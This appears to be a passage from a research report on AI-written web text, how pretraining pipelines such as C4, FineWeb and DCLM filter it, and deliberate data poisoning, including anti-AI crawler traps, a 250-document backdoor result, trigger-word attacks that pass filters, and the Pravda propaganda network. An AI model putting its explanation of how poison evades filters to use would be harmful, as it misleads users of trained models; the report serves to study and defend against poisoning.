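He and Govindan's software examines 15 English pages from each site. Each page must have at least 200 tokens of ordinary prose, most of it not repeated on the site's other pages. The software scores each page with Binoculars, and a small classifier then classifies the site based on the spread of its 15 scores. They trained and tested the classifier on 10,000 sites from a 2014 crawl, which predates modern language models, and on 1,172 altered versions of such sites in which they had replaced the main text with model-written text.

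In at least nine out of ten trials, the classifier wrongly flagged at most 0.12% of the human-written sites and missed at most 1.5% of the altered ones. With only one page per site, it missed up to 15.2% of the altered sites. Its false positives included htmlbible.com, because the Bible is as predictable to a language model as the model's own writing.

The low rate of false alarms matters because most sites are still human-written. If 5% of sites were machine-written, a detector that wrongly flagged 1% of the human-written sites would be wrong about roughly one in six of the sites it flagged. If it wrongly flagged only 0.12% of them, it would be wrong about one in 45.

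He and Govindan applied the method to 117,069 sites that Common Crawl had archived between 2020 and July 2026, and classed 7.3% of them as mostly machine-written. Among sites that first appeared in their data in the second half of 2022, the share was 2.0%. It rose to 25.0% for those that first appeared in the first half of 2025, and was 20.9% for the 2,839 that first appeared in early 2026.

The apparent fall after early 2025 probably reflects newer language models whose text is harder to detect. In 2025 Binoculars detected nearly all of the test sites that He and Govindan had made with the website builder Wix. After Wix updated its builder in September 2026, they made 67 more, and Binoculars detected none. It also missed every test site written by GPT-6 Sol or Claude Opus 5.5. The researchers therefore treat their figures as lower bounds. Pangram's paid detector correctly classified all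 1,320 pages in a small trial, but checking 100,000 sites with it would have cost more than $100,000, compared with about $300 for Binoculars.

They also ran 10,000 how-to searches on Bing between February and August 2025, and could classify 18,169 of the sites in the results. They classed 13.6% of these as mostly machine-written. At least one such site appeared in the top ten results for 43.8% of the searches. Bing seems to have ranked these sites almost as well as the others, with a median position of 12 against 11.

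Two thirds of the machine-written sites in Bing's results had pages in the Internet Archive from before 2023, but a third of those had been dormant, parked or barely used. CGS.org once belonged to a non-profit, the Center for Governmental Studies, and later hosted generic posts on subjects from weather to tattoos. Other sites had been active and switched to AI-written text. Among sites with enough archived pages to compare, the number of new pages the Internet Archive found after ChatGPT's release more than doubled on machine-written sites and fell by about 30% on the rest.

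Some operators run many sites. Of the machine-written sites with a Google AdSense account, 17.3% shared the account with another site in the study, compared with 8.8% of the other sites. The largest group, 18 sites under one account, had more than 290,000 posts. Each site covered a narrow subject, such as eggs, and credited every article to one invented author with an AI-generated portrait.

Another 32 sites looked alike and ran on identical code. They had no advertisements or affiliate links, but all linked to sites in SAPE, a Russian network whose customers pay for links to improve their search rankings. The 32 sites seem to be a link farm, with machine-written articles to disguise it.

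Of the machine-written sites from Common Crawl, 79.6% had a clear financial motive, compared with 59.9% of the other sites. In the Bing results, machine-written sites were about as likely as others to have a financial motive. Across both samples, machine-written sites were less likely to offer subscriptions or take donations (3.1% compared with 8.6%), which suggests that they rely more on one-off visits. A financial motive is not in itself a sign of content farming, since many of the sites belonged to ordinary businesses such as plumbers and clinics.

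He and Govindan found no advertisements or affiliate links on 1,506 machine-written publishing sites, some of them about birds, gemstones or tyres. They suggest that some of the sites are hobbies, experiments or unfinished projects. A poisoner's site without advertisements would not look unusual among them.

### Why the estimates differ

Other recent estimates of the share of published text that involves AI range from about a tenth to three quarters. He and Govindan cite a 2025 study by the SEO company Ahrefs that, according to its title, found AI content in 74% of new web pages. Visokay and colleagues describe two lower estimates. Dolezal and others found AI-generated or AI-assisted text in about 35% of new English pages in the Internet Archive by mid-2025, and Graphite, another SEO company, classed nearly half of the English articles it sampled from Common Crawl as mainly AI-generated.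 About 9% of 186,000 American newspaper articles from summer 2025 showed signs of AI use.

| Study | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ahrefs | New pages with any AI content, 2025 | 74% |
| Graphite | New English articles that are mainly AI-generated, early 2026 | Nearly half |
| Dolezal and colleagues | New English pages with AI-generated or AI-assisted text, one per host name, mid-2025 | About 35% |
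| Visokay and colleagues | All English-only pages with AI-generated or AI-edited text, August 2026 | 32.8% |
| Visokay and colleagues | The same for all languages | 24% |
| He and Govindan | Mostly machine-written English sites, 2020 to July 2026 | 7.3% |

Much of the disagreement arises because some estimates measure new pages and others measure all pages. About a third of the addresses in the August 2026 crawl were new. In a hypothetical case where half of those pages and 10% of the older ones contained AI text, the share for the whole crawl would be 23%. Graphite found that the AI share of new articles was roughly stable from early 2025 to early 2026, while Visokay and colleagues found that the share of all pages was rising faster than before. Both can be true, because machine-written pages accumulate even when their share of new publishing stays level.

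Estimates also depend on whether they count pages or sites. If half the sites on the web each used AI on one page in five, 10% of pages would contain AI text but no site would be mostly machine-written. He and Govindan also classify only sites with at least 15 suitable English pages, which leaves out many of the small sites where Visokay and colleagues found the most AI text.

Detectors account for some of the remaining difference. The Pew Research Center's August 2026 study also sampled English pages from Common Crawl, 10,000 from each crawl it used, but it reported the share that open Pangram flagged without correcting for the detector's mistakes. Pangram's false positives and false negatives cancel out when the true share is about 14%, according to the formula above and the English error rates. An uncorrected count is too high when the true share is below 14% and too low when it is above.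 If the true share were 32.8%, as Visokay and colleagues estimate for English-only pages in August 2026, Pangram would flag about 27%.

For a developer training on English text from a recent crawl, the best available estimate of mass-produced text is probably about one page in three before filtering. He and Govindan's figure of 20.9% is a better estimate of the share of new sites written mostly by a language model, but it misses many sites built with the newest models.

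### Machine-written text, spam and poison

None of these figures measures spam. A legitimate roofing contractor can use an AI website builder without deceiving anyone. The 2017 link-spam cluster was spam, but it was online five years before ChatGPT. Spam and AI-generated text overlap in AI content farms. He and Govindan's groups of sites under one owner probably come closest to measuring these farms, but they leave out farms whose owners use a separate advertising account for each site.

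Spam isn't usually meant to poison training data either. The egg site's operator gains nothing if a language model repeats one of the site's mistakes. A poisoner, by contrast, might carefully write a few hundred pages by hand and rent space for them on respected sites. The AI detectors and Common Crawl's tests for link farms would probably miss those pages.

If a poisoner did use a language model, the pages would be hard to find among other AI text. Ten thousand pages praising a supplement would be about 0.003% of the roughly 300 million pages with AI text in the August 2026 crawl. An investigator with a perfect AI detector would still have to search all 300 million.

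## What filtering removes and what reaches finished corpora

Most crawled pages never reach a language model, whoever wrote them. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (Penedo, Malartic and colleagues, 2023) describes building RefinedWeb, a corpus of English text, from Common Crawl's archive. Blocking some addresses, extracting the text and discarding other languages left 48% of the pages. Rules against low-quality text reduced this to 23%, and removing duplicates reduced it to about 10%. Most of the pages lost in the first stage were removed because of their language, and that filter would not remove an English-language content farm.

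### Addresses, text extraction and language

The first check uses only a page's address. For RefinedWeb, Penedo and colleagues used a blocklist of about 4.6 million domains designed for universities. Nearly 99% of the entries were adult sites, and only 1,365 were online casinos. No category covered content farms or link farms. In a trial on 832 million pages, the list matched 0.73%. Some of these matches came from blogging platforms and pop-culture news sites, which the researchers then removed from the list.

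The next step is to extract the text from each page. Common Crawl's ready-made text files include menus and advertisements, so many developers instead run software on the page's code that tries to find the main text. *DataComp-LM* (2024), a large comparison of ways to prepare training data, reports that this raised the average score of small test models from 20.7 to about 24, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect.

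Text extraction defeats much of a link farm's purpose. RefinedWeb's builders deleted all web addresses from the text, which leaves little of a page that consists mostly of links. But the article that a blog network puts around a paid link can remain, as can a paragraph that an attacker adds to an article on a hacked site.

A small classifier then estimates which language each page is in. RefinedWeb and FineWeb, a later and larger corpus, keep pages that score at least 0.65 for English. C4, an older corpus built from one crawl, requires 0.99. A page that scores low for every language usually contains no natural text, so this step also removes some pages of codes and symbols. It removes Chinese spam from an English corpus, but not from a Chinese or multilingual one.

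### Rules about the form of a page

Many pipelines then apply the filtering rules used for Gopher, a language model that DeepMind announced in 2021. The rules reject pages that are very short, are repetitive or contain too many symbols. Penedo and colleagues adopted them for RefinedWeb because a significant fraction of crawled pages were machine-generated spam, mostly lists of keywords, stock phrases or special characters. Ntoulas and colleagues had measured similar features in spam pages from 2004.

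Some filtering rules target search spam directly. *The BigScience ROOTS Corpus* (2023) describes a multilingual corpus with a rule against pages that have too few function words, such as "the" and "of". The rule was meant to remove SEO pages, since a page stuffed with search terms has few of these words. The corpus's builders also asked contributors to list words in their own languages that would identify pornographic spam.

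C4's rules drop any line that has fewer than three words or does not end in a punctuation mark. They also discard pages with fewer than five sentences and pages that contain a word from a list of obscene terms. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), an audit of C4, counted 1.1 billion English pages before cleaning, 395 million after every step except the word list, and 365 million in the finished corpus. The word list removed 7.6% of the pages but 21% of the tokens, so the pages it removed were longer than average. In a sample of 100,000 removed pages, only 31% belonged to groups with largely sexual content. Other groups concerned medicine, law and politics.

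Such rules remove some kinds of commercial pages more often than others. *AboutMe* (2024), a study of how filters affect different kinds of websites, found that the Gopher rules removed 47% of the pages in a group about fashion and brands but 19% of those in a group about law firms. In both groups, the most common reason for removal was page length, which has little to do with whether a page's content is honest.

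Penedo also led the work on FineWeb. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) reports how much text individual filtering rules remove. C4's punctuation rule alone would have cut around 30% of the tokens, which the team considered excessive. They instead wrote three narrower rules about punctuation, repeated lines and short lines, which together removed about 22%.

The filtering rules work best against the crude spam that researchers designed them to catch. They would probably miss a language model's article on carpet stains, as would the 2006 spam classifier.

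### Duplicate removal

Content farms often reuse text, so duplicate removal is one of the stronger defences against them. Identical pages are easy to find, but pages that differ only in a company name or a phone number need an approximate method. The usual one, MinHash, treats each page as a set of short overlapping runs of words and measures how much two sets have in common:

similarity of two pages = runs that both contain ÷ runs that either contains

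Comparing every pair of pages would take too long. The software therefore gives each page a list of numbers, calculated so that two pages' numbers match about as often as their runs do. It divides the list into r groups of b numbers and treats two pages as duplicates if every number matches in at least one group. If s is their similarity, then

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − s^b)^r

RefinedWeb compared pages using 450 groups of 20 hashes, which catches 76% of pairs with a similarity of 0.75 and 99.4% of pairs at 0.8. It kept one page from each set of duplicates. A second step deleted every copy of any passage of at least 50 tokens that occurred more than once.

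The largest sets that Penedo and colleagues found each contained hundreds of thousands of pages. They included cookie notices, pages offering a domain for sale, and pages on more than 80 domains that shared a passage of shopping text. The method also finds placeholder SEO text repeated across websites. Removing repeated text matters more for larger models. The researchers cite earlier work in which a hundred copies of a text harmed a model with a billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), while even a few copies could have an outsized effect on one with 175 billion.

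FineWeb's developers found that removing duplicates can also increase the proportion of spam in a corpus. They first removed duplicates across all 96 crawls in their collection, starting with the newest, which eliminated as much as 90% of the text in the oldest crawls. They then trained one model on the text left from a 2013 crawl and another on text removed from it. The model trained on the removed text performed better, and the remaining text contained more advertisements and incoherent lists of keywords.

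Removing duplicates between crawls probably discards more good pages than spam from the 2013 crawl, because good pages stay online for years. Later crawls collect them again, so the software discards the 2013 copy as a duplicate. Spam sites are often short-lived, as Nagel observed, so the 2013 copy of a spam page may be the only one, in which case it is kept. Penedo and colleagues therefore removed duplicates only within each crawl, so a page that stays online for years can appear in FineWeb many times.

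Duplicate removal does little against a content farm that has a language model write every article from scratch. Two generated articles on removing the same stain may give the same advice but share too few word sequences for MinHash to match them.

### Learned quality classifiers

Some pipelines end with a quality classifier. *DataComp-LM* (DCLM) describes classifiers trained on about 400,000 documents, half of them good examples and half ordinary web pages. The best one took its good examples from a set of instructions and answers and from a Reddit forum where users explain things in simple terms. A test model trained on the pages this classifier chose scored 41.0, compared with 35.7 when the good examples came from Wikipedia. The finished corpus, DCLM-Baseline, keeps only the top-scoring 10% of pages at this step.

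*Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) describes the classifier's reference text as mostly conversations with GPT-4. The classifier could therefore favour articles from an AI content farm, which come from similar models and may have a similar style.

DCLM also tested keeping only the 20% of pages with the highest PageRank. The resulting model scored 26.1, slightly below the 27.5 without this step. The most successful filter tested uses only a page's words, so a link farm can help a page get crawled but can't help it pass that filter.

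To create FineWeb-Edu, a subset of FineWeb, Penedo and colleagues had the language model Llama 3 rate 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. They then trained a small classifier to imitate the ratings and kept the pages it scored at least 3. This cut the dataset from 15 trillion tokens to 1.3 trillion and raised a test model's score on MMLU, a set of exam questions, from 33% to 37%. Much advertising copy would fail such a filter, but a plausible explanation with wrong facts might pass.

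Wettig and colleagues sorted pages into 24 formats, including "Spam / Ads" for keyword stuffing, short advertisements and pages without an apparent purpose. Their small classifier agreed with a much larger model on 91.8% of the pages the larger model was confident about. A developer could use the classifier to drop every page in the spam category. However, it would probably label a content farm's article "Tutorial" or "Listicle", because it sorts pages by style and apparent purpose.

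The researchers also calculated which mixture of formats would most improve scores on two benchmarks. For HellaSwag, a test of common sense, the best mixture contained many more tutorials than the original corpus. A developer who used that mixture would increase the share of how-to pages, the kind of text eHow published.

### C4, FineWeb and DCLM compared

| | C4 | FineWeb | DCLM-Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
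| Source | One crawl, April 2019 | 96 crawls at first release | All crawls before 2023 |
| Text extraction | Common Crawl's ready-made text | Main text from the page's code | Main text from the page's code |
| Rules | Punctuation, length, obscene words | Gopher's rules, most of C4's and three new ones | RefinedWeb's rules |
| Duplicates | Repeated three-sentence passages | Similar pages within each crawl | Repeated pages and paragraphs |
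| Quality classifier | None | None, except in FineWeb-Edu | Keeps the top 10% |
| Size in tokens | 156 billion | 15 trillion | 3.8 trillion |

DCLM's corpus contains about 1.6% of the 240 trillion tokens its builders started with. C4 is the smallest of the three corpora because it comes from a single crawl, but in one recent test its rules let through a larger share of pages than the other two pipelines did.

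### Deliberately wrong text in the same pipelines

Some opponents of AI run software that feeds bad text to crawlers. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) followed the output of three such tools. Poison Fountain generates technical documentation, news and computer code with deliberate errors. Nepenthes and Iocaine are crawler traps, which produce endless linked pages to waste crawlers' time. Nepenthes strings words together according to how often they follow one another in real text, so its sentences look normal but make no sense. Iocaine produces titles, strings of words and links.

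The researchers found eight websites that Reddit users had publicly identified as serving this kind of text. Common Crawl had stored 564 distinct documents of output from three of them between January and June 2026: 495 from a Nepenthes trap, 55 from a blogger's home-made trap and 14 from Poison Fountain. It had stored no output from the other five, in one case because the site blocked AI crawlers and in another because the site sent the crawler only error responses. The tools' own developers ran all three captured sites, so the count is little evidence of how far ordinary website owners have spread such text.

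Two earlier crawls, from 2025, contained 36 pages from the Nepenthes trap. The researchers searched the parts of FineWeb drawn from those crawls, more than 443 million documents, and found one of the pages. It included a nonsensical sentence about the Red Sox, the Dutch and the population of Las Vegas, but FineWeb's language filter had scored the page as English with 98.5% confidence. In the researchers' copy of the FineWeb pipeline, 3.0% of archived pages from this trap survived, which is consistent with finding one of the 36.

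They also ran each tool's output through copies of three text pipelines, alongside 1,904 unfiltered pages from Common Crawl.

| Text | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered Common Crawl pages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
| Poison Fountain text | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Nepenthes, imitating books | 5.6% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Nepenthes, imitating web pages | 6.7% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Iocaine | 0.0% | 3.8% | 0.0% |
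| Real technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |

Among unfiltered web pages that passed the language check, 33.2% survived FineWeb and 46.8% survived C4. Poison Fountain's text survived FineWeb much less often and C4 about as often. Its survival rates look higher than the ordinary web's when all unfiltered pages are counted, mainly because only 28.1% of those pages were in English. The DCLM figures are too small to support fine comparisons, since 0.2% of 1,904 pages is about four pages.

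FineWeb's filters removed most of Poison Fountain's text, but 97.2% of the removals came from one rule that tests the make-up of a page's words, not its accuracy. The same rule removed an even larger share of genuine technical documentation, of which only 0.3% survived. The Poison Fountain pages that passed the filters were no more accurate than the rest. Researchers checked 158 of its text documents by hand and found at least one defect, such as an invented fact, in 69.6% of them. The filters kept 27 of the 158, and 23 of those were defective.

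The filters check a page's form but not whether its statements are true. Learned classifiers have the same weakness. DCLM's classifier scored 42.6% of Poison Fountain's text above its passing threshold, compared with 11.2% of real English pages from the unfiltered crawl. It also passed 89.7% of Iocaine's word strings when the researchers ran it on them directly, although earlier pipeline steps had removed them all. The blogger's trap produced text as meaningless as Nepenthes' text, but 69.1% of the trap's archived pages passed FineWeb's filters and 63.6% passed C4's.

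Filtering removed an even smaller share of computer code. A copy of the pipeline for StarCoder2, a model that writes code, kept 93.6% of Poison Fountain's code, compared with 95.0% of unfiltered code from the hosting site GitHub. About two thirds of Poison Fountain's code was defective before filtering, and nearly the same proportion was defective afterwards. StarCoder2's pipeline takes code from public repositories, not web pages, so Poison Fountain's code would enter it only if someone uploaded the code to a public repository.

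Zhang and colleagues also tested three published attacks that other researchers had shown to change a model's behaviour. They ran each poisoned document and its clean original through the filters. The survival rates never differed by more than 6.4 percentage points, and in some tests the poisoned version survived more often. One attack placed a rare trigger word in film reviews, and all three text pipelines passed the poisoned reviews at the same rate as the clean ones. A filter that measures how predictable text is caught a few of them, but none of the three pipelines includes such a filter.

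The published attacks targeted smaller, specialised training sets, not crawled web pages, so the test shows only how the filters handle the text. The researchers did not train a model on any of the output. They also could not test private pipelines, such as those of OpenAI and Google, which may include checks that the public ones lack.

### Gambling slogans in GPT-4o's vocabulary

OpenAI does not publish GPT-4o's training data, but it does publish the model's vocabulary, the fixed list of tokens into which the model divides text. *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined the tokens that contain more than two Chinese characters and classed 773 of them (46.6%) as polluted, including 459 related to online gambling and 219 to pornography. Several later OpenAI models, including GPT-5, use the same vocabulary.

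A developer normally builds the vocabulary before training the model. The usual method, byte-pair encoding, starts with single bytes, the units in which computers store text. It joins the most common pair of neighbouring tokens in a sample of text into a new token, and repeats this until the vocabulary is full. A phrase therefore becomes a single token only if it is common in the sample. Each new token gets the next number, so more common phrases tend to have lower numbers.

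This is how a token's rank gives a rough idea of its frequency. The researchers assumed a relationship of the form

frequency ≈ A × rank^(−c)

and estimated A and c from public corpora in which they could count the tokens. If c were 1, the token ranked 100,000th would occur half as often as the one ranked 50,000th. There is also a firm upper limit, because a phrase can't occur more often than any of its parts.

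Most Chinese words have only one or two characters, so a longer token usually comes from a phrase that many pages repeat exactly. Gambling sites repeat their slogans this way, while ordinary writers vary their wording. A small share of the text can therefore supply a large share of the long tokens, and the 46.6% figure does not mean that nearly half of GPT-4o's Chinese training text was spam.

The researchers could compare their method with a direct count for mC4, a multilingual version of C4. The polluted share of the Chinese text was 3.13% by their method and 2.14% by the count. One page they examined contained a 2019 Chinese news article with gambling text before and after it, and the name of one lottery game appeared 67 times. The researchers do not explain how the gambling text got there, but a filter that judges whole pages could easily keep it along with the article.

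The estimates for GPT-4o are much less certain. The researchers focused on one polluted token, the name of a Japanese pornographic actress, which ranks 185,946th in GPT-4o's vocabulary. From that rank they estimated that pages related to her made up about 0.5% of the training data, although they call this a share of all the data in some places and of the Chinese data in others. As a check, they added such pages to a public corpus at that rate and built a new vocabulary from it. The name ranked 181,497th, close to its rank in GPT-4o's. That makes the estimate plausible, but a different mixture of other text could produce a similar rank.

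They also reported that the name appeared about 2.6 times as often as a common Chinese word for "hello". But the two tokens' ranks differ by only 1.4%, so their formula should give almost equal frequencies. The discrepancy probably arises because their calculation weights tokens by length, and the name has five characters while the greeting has two.

How reliable the method's error range is also depends on the corpus. When the researchers used one public corpus to predict frequencies in another, the true frequency usually fell within the predicted range at least 96% of the time. For Dolma, whose word distribution is somewhat different, the figure was only 60–69%.

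GPT-4o correctly explained 43.7% of the polluted tokens, compared with 88.0% of normal Chinese tokens, and repeated 54.2% of them exactly, compared with 96.0%. GPT-4 Turbo, whose older vocabulary contains none of these tokens, repeated them all. The researchers think that the phrases appeared in GPT-4o's pre-training data but not in later stages of training. Alternatively, OpenAI may have built the vocabulary from a sample that contained spam, then filtered out much of the spam before training the model, which would leave tokens for phrases that rarely appeared in the training data.

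The vocabulary is therefore strong evidence that commercial spam got into text OpenAI collected, but weaker evidence of how much of it the model learned from. Polluted tokens are far rarer in other developers' vocabularies. For example, they make up 1.00% of the long Chinese tokens in Alibaba's Qwen models and 0.17% in DeepSeek's. Even these figures may be too high, because the researchers' definition of pollution includes iQiYi, a large Chinese video service, and phrases such as "play game".

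### Audits of finished corpora

Outsiders can check which websites a corpus contains if its developer publishes it. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* found that a patent database supplied more text to C4 than any other site. Wikipedia, the New York Times, the Los Angeles Times and several scientific publishers were also among the top 25. The database used software to translate foreign patents, so some of its text was machine-generated long before ChatGPT. More than a tenth of the patents came from offices that require a language other than English.

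A list of the largest sites reveals little about spam, however, because most sites contribute very few pages. In a cleaned sample of 200 billion tokens from Common Crawl, Wettig and colleagues counted about 18,500 domains with more than 1,000 pages each and 14.7 million with fewer. An auditor could check the larger domains by hand in a few months, but a small content farm would be among the smaller ones, which are too numerous to check that way.

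*Practical Datasets for Analyzing LLM Corpora Derived from Common Crawl* (Hagar and Bandy, 2025) provides two datasets that make a more systematic audit possible. One has statistics on the domains in 96 Common Crawl crawls, and the other lists the addresses of pages in C4, RefinedWeb and the multilingual corpus CulturaX. For a corpus whose source crawls are known, a researcher could count the pages from known content farms in the crawls and in the corpus, and so calculate what share of them reached the corpus, which none of the pipeline tests measured. But the three corpora date from 2023 or earlier, so they are more useful for studying older farms such as eHow than the AI content farms on recent lists.

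According to Common Crawl's *Announcing GneissWeb Annotations* (2025), users can see whether each page in newer crawls passes a quality filter developed by IBM. They can also look for sites that rank high by links but score low for quality, which might reveal link farms. A site with fluent but false articles could still score well on both measures.

### Why leftover spam usually does little harm

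Some spam gets through every pipeline, yet models trained on the resulting corpora work well. When Penedo and colleagues, while developing FineWeb, added the three rules that removed about 22% of the tokens, the average benchmark score of their test models rose by only about 1%. Those models had only 1.7 billion parameters, but the result suggests that a moderate amount of poor text wastes computing power more than it harms the model.

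Ordinary spam gives a model conflicting information, so no single content farm has much influence on its answers. One farm may recommend salt for a red wine stain, another soda water and a third its own cleaning product, while better sources describe what works, and the model learns from all of them. Spam also tends to appear near other spam, so a model that has learned which gambling slogan follows another will mostly use that knowledge when its input contains such slogans, and few users' questions do.

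Someone who writes text to cause harm can avoid both limits. They can make the same claim on every page and choose a subject few others have written about, so little better text outweighs theirs. A backdoor depends on a trigger phrase that ordinary pages don't contain, so even in a corpus with plenty of good text, almost none of it teaches the model a different response to that phrase.

The benchmarks that developers use to choose filters would not reveal such an attack either. FineWeb's builders used eight general tests of knowledge and common sense. A model could get the same scores on all eight whether or not it had learned to recommend a particular supplement.

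Filtering out 90% of ordinary junk is enough if the remaining 10% is a small part of the corpus. With poison, the number of documents left may matter more than their share. In their study of anti-AI tools, Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment in which 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. In a corpus of hundreds of millions of documents, 250 would not visibly change the average quality.

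## Networks that publish for AI systems to read

The Pravda network is a group of pro-Kremlin news sites that, by one estimate, publishes more than 400 articles an hour and has almost no human readers. Several research groups have concluded that its articles are meant for software to read. The network is the best-documented possible case of deliberate corpus poisoning, and researchers have searched training data for its pages and tested whether chatbots repeat its claims.

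### How the Pravda network operates

Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign interference online, exposed the network in February 2024 and traced it to TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea. The sites carry no original reporting. Software copies items from Russian state media such as RT and TASS and from pro-Russian Telegram channels, translates them, and posts them on sites aimed at particular countries, languages or public figures. The translation is often crude. *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (American Sunlight Project, 2025) reproduces a Chinese-language article that spells BRICS, the group of emerging economies, as "BRIKS", following the Russian spelling.

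At first each country's site had its own domain, such as pravda-fr.com. The operators later moved the sites to subdomains of news-pravda.com, such as fr.news-pravda.com. By February 2025 the American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, knew of 182 domains and subdomains belonging to 97 sites. *Russia’s so-called “Pravda” network expands worldwide* (2025), by DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council think tank, describes 140 subdomains aimed at more than 83 countries and regions. Sharing one domain may have helped the sites get crawled, because links to any of the subdomains now count towards Common Crawl's score for news-pravda.com.

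The commonly cited figure for the network's output, 3.6 million articles a year, is an extrapolation. The American Sunlight Project picked ten of the 97 sites at random and counted the articles each published in 48 hours. The counts ranged from 3 on the Guinea-Bissau site to 1,112 on the Serbian-language one, with an average of 213.4. From that average, the project estimated that the whole network published about 20,000 articles every 48 hours, or more than 3.6 million a year.

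The Serbian site supplied more than half of the articles in the sample, so ten other sites could have given a very different total. The US site, which was not in the sample, published 3,474 articles in 48 hours, more than all ten sampled sites together. The project therefore considers its estimate too low. Later accounts, including NewsGuard's, give 3.6 million articles as the total for 2024, but the project took its sample in January and February 2025. DFRLab's *The Pravda Network* reports more than 3.7 million articles from a dashboard that tracks the sites directly. If that total goes back to the network's launch, the yearly average was below 3.6 million.

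The number of distinct texts is much smaller, because the operators post the same item on many sites and in many languages. Removing duplicates would catch identical copies but miss translations.

Few people visit the network's sites. The US site had 955 visits in December 2024, and the average visit lasted 29 seconds. (NewsGuard gives the same number of monthly visitors for a different site in the network, so one of the two sources may have attributed the figure to the wrong site.) By comparison, RT's website draws an estimated 14.4 million visitors a month. Half of the network's 67 Telegram channels had eight followers or fewer.

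The American Sunlight Project inferred the sites' intent mainly from how badly they serve people. They have no search function, pictures overlap the text, and scrolling often fails. The project concluded that the most likely audience is the crawlers that collect text for search engines and language models, and called the technique LLM grooming. It added two explanations that could also be true. The operators may want to saturate the web so that other sites quote them, or to make claims more believable by having people see them in several places.

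One of the project's supporting arguments is weak because the project dates the network to February 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release, while NewsGuard dates the launch to April 2022, before ChatGPT existed. An operation that reports article counts to its funders could also produce high volume and poor design. Alyukov and colleagues note that Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets. Viginum found that the operators used SEO, but SEO could serve retrieval as well as training.

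### Pravda articles in Common Crawl

DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline*, an audit published in April 2026, reports that Common Crawl's archive held 37 of the network's English-language pages in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. DFRLab thinks the crawler began to rate the domain more highly, and adds that the operators make crawling easy with a sitemap that lists their pages. But the sitemap grew much faster than the number of archived pages, perhaps because the domain had reached its page limit.

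A single monthly crawl contains about 2 billion pages, so 40,000 pages would be 0.002% of one crawl, and these accumulated over many crawls. DFRLab still expects such a concentration of propaganda to "almost certainly skew" future models' answers on Russian foreign policy, but it did not test that prediction. The prediction could be right for narrow subjects, on which a few thousand pages may be a large share of everything published, though the domain's total page count doesn't show how many pages cover any one subject.

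DFRLab tested whether propaganda had reached Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large Meta model that has been pre-trained but not fine-tuned as a chatbot. The researchers gave it the opening sentence of a known article and let it continue. A model that reproduces the rest nearly word for word was almost certainly trained on the text.

| Material | What Common Crawl held | What the model produced |
|---|---|---|
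| RT article on supposed US biolabs in Ukraine, January 2023 | At least 17 captures in 2023 | The article, almost word for word |
| "Reliable Russian News", part of Russia's Doppelgänger operation | Nearly 10,000 pages by the end of 2023 | No recognisable articles |
| Articles from Glassbridge, a network run by Chinese PR firms | Pages without their text | No recognisable articles |
| Chinese state television's press release on an Iraq War documentary, 2023 | Readable text | The release, almost word for word |
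| Pravda network, English site | About 40,000 pages by November 2025 | Not testable, because most pages postdate the model's training data |

The RT result is good evidence that a state outlet's false story can pass from the web into a leading developer's model. But RT is a large, well-linked site, and other sites may have copied the article, so the result is weak evidence about what an obscure network could do. DFRLab also tested only whether the model would recite the article when given its first sentence, not whether it would assert the article's claims when a user asked about biolabs.

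The Doppelgänger result shows that thousands of archived pages may leave no trace that this test can detect. Meta may have filtered them out. The model may instead have learned from them without memorising any, since DFRLab attributes the RT result to the many captures of that one article.

Glassbridge failed because its pages load their text with JavaScript, code that runs in the reader's browser, and Common Crawl's crawler does not run JavaScript. The crawler therefore stored empty page frames. Anyone who knew how the crawler works could easily have avoided this mistake, which suggests that Glassbridge's operators were not designing pages for Common Crawl.

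### Counting pages from 306 domains

In *The Digital Poisoners*, Brandizzi searched far more text. He had worked on the training of Teuken, a multilingual language model, and already had Common Crawl data from 2013 to 2024. He used lists from DFRLab and the security company Recorded Future to compile a list of 306 domains associated with the Pravda network, then looked for them in 29.1 billion documents. He also searched Nemotron, a corpus that the chip maker NVIDIA had filtered and divided by quality.

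| Text searched | Documents from the 306 domains | Rate per million |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, 2013 | 3,783 | Not given |
| Common Crawl, 2020 | 879,992 | Not given |
| Common Crawl, 2024 | 1,966,501 | Not given |
| Nemotron, low-quality part | 6,920 | 2 |
| Nemotron, high-quality part | 21,998 | 30 |

The 2024 documents alone make up 0.007% of all the documents he processed. English pages would probably add to this, but he lacked the computing power to analyse them.

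These numbers are hard to reconcile with what other researchers know about the network. It did not exist in 2020, when Brandizzi's count was already close to 900,000. The network belongs to a larger group of sites called Portal Kombat. Parts of that group are older, but those sites target Russia and Ukraine, and about 40 of the sites NewsGuard lists publish in Russian. Russian is not among the five most common languages in Brandizzi's results. The top three are Ukrainian (34%), Slovak (34%) and Portuguese (9%).

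"Pravda" means "truth" and is a common name for newspapers, including the long-established Ukrainska Pravda in Ukraine and Pravda in Slovakia. Brandizzi began by searching for any address that contained the word. If the domain list still included these newspapers, that would explain both the languages and the early dates. It would also explain the higher rate in the high-quality part of Nemotron, because a quality filter should prefer professional journalism. Brandizzi instead takes that rate as a sign that filters struggle with subtle propaganda.

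His own analysis of content supports the same conclusion. He used an embedding model, which turns text into numbers that represent its meaning, to compare the documents with phrases such as "special military operation" and "Nazi regime in Kyiv". Only about 2.68% of the documents qualified as what he calls hardcore propaganda. If that share held in every year, the 2024 data would contain about 53,000 such documents, and Nemotron's high-quality part about 590. Some of these may be critical reporting, because an article that exposes a propaganda phrase also resembles it.

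### State media in finished corpora

Ordinary state media contribute far more text to training data than any covert network does. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) describes 118 million state media articles, taken from the FineWeb corpora by matching pages against a database of state-controlled outlets. Their share is highest in languages with little other text online, such as Uyghur, where they make up 17.8% of all the web data.

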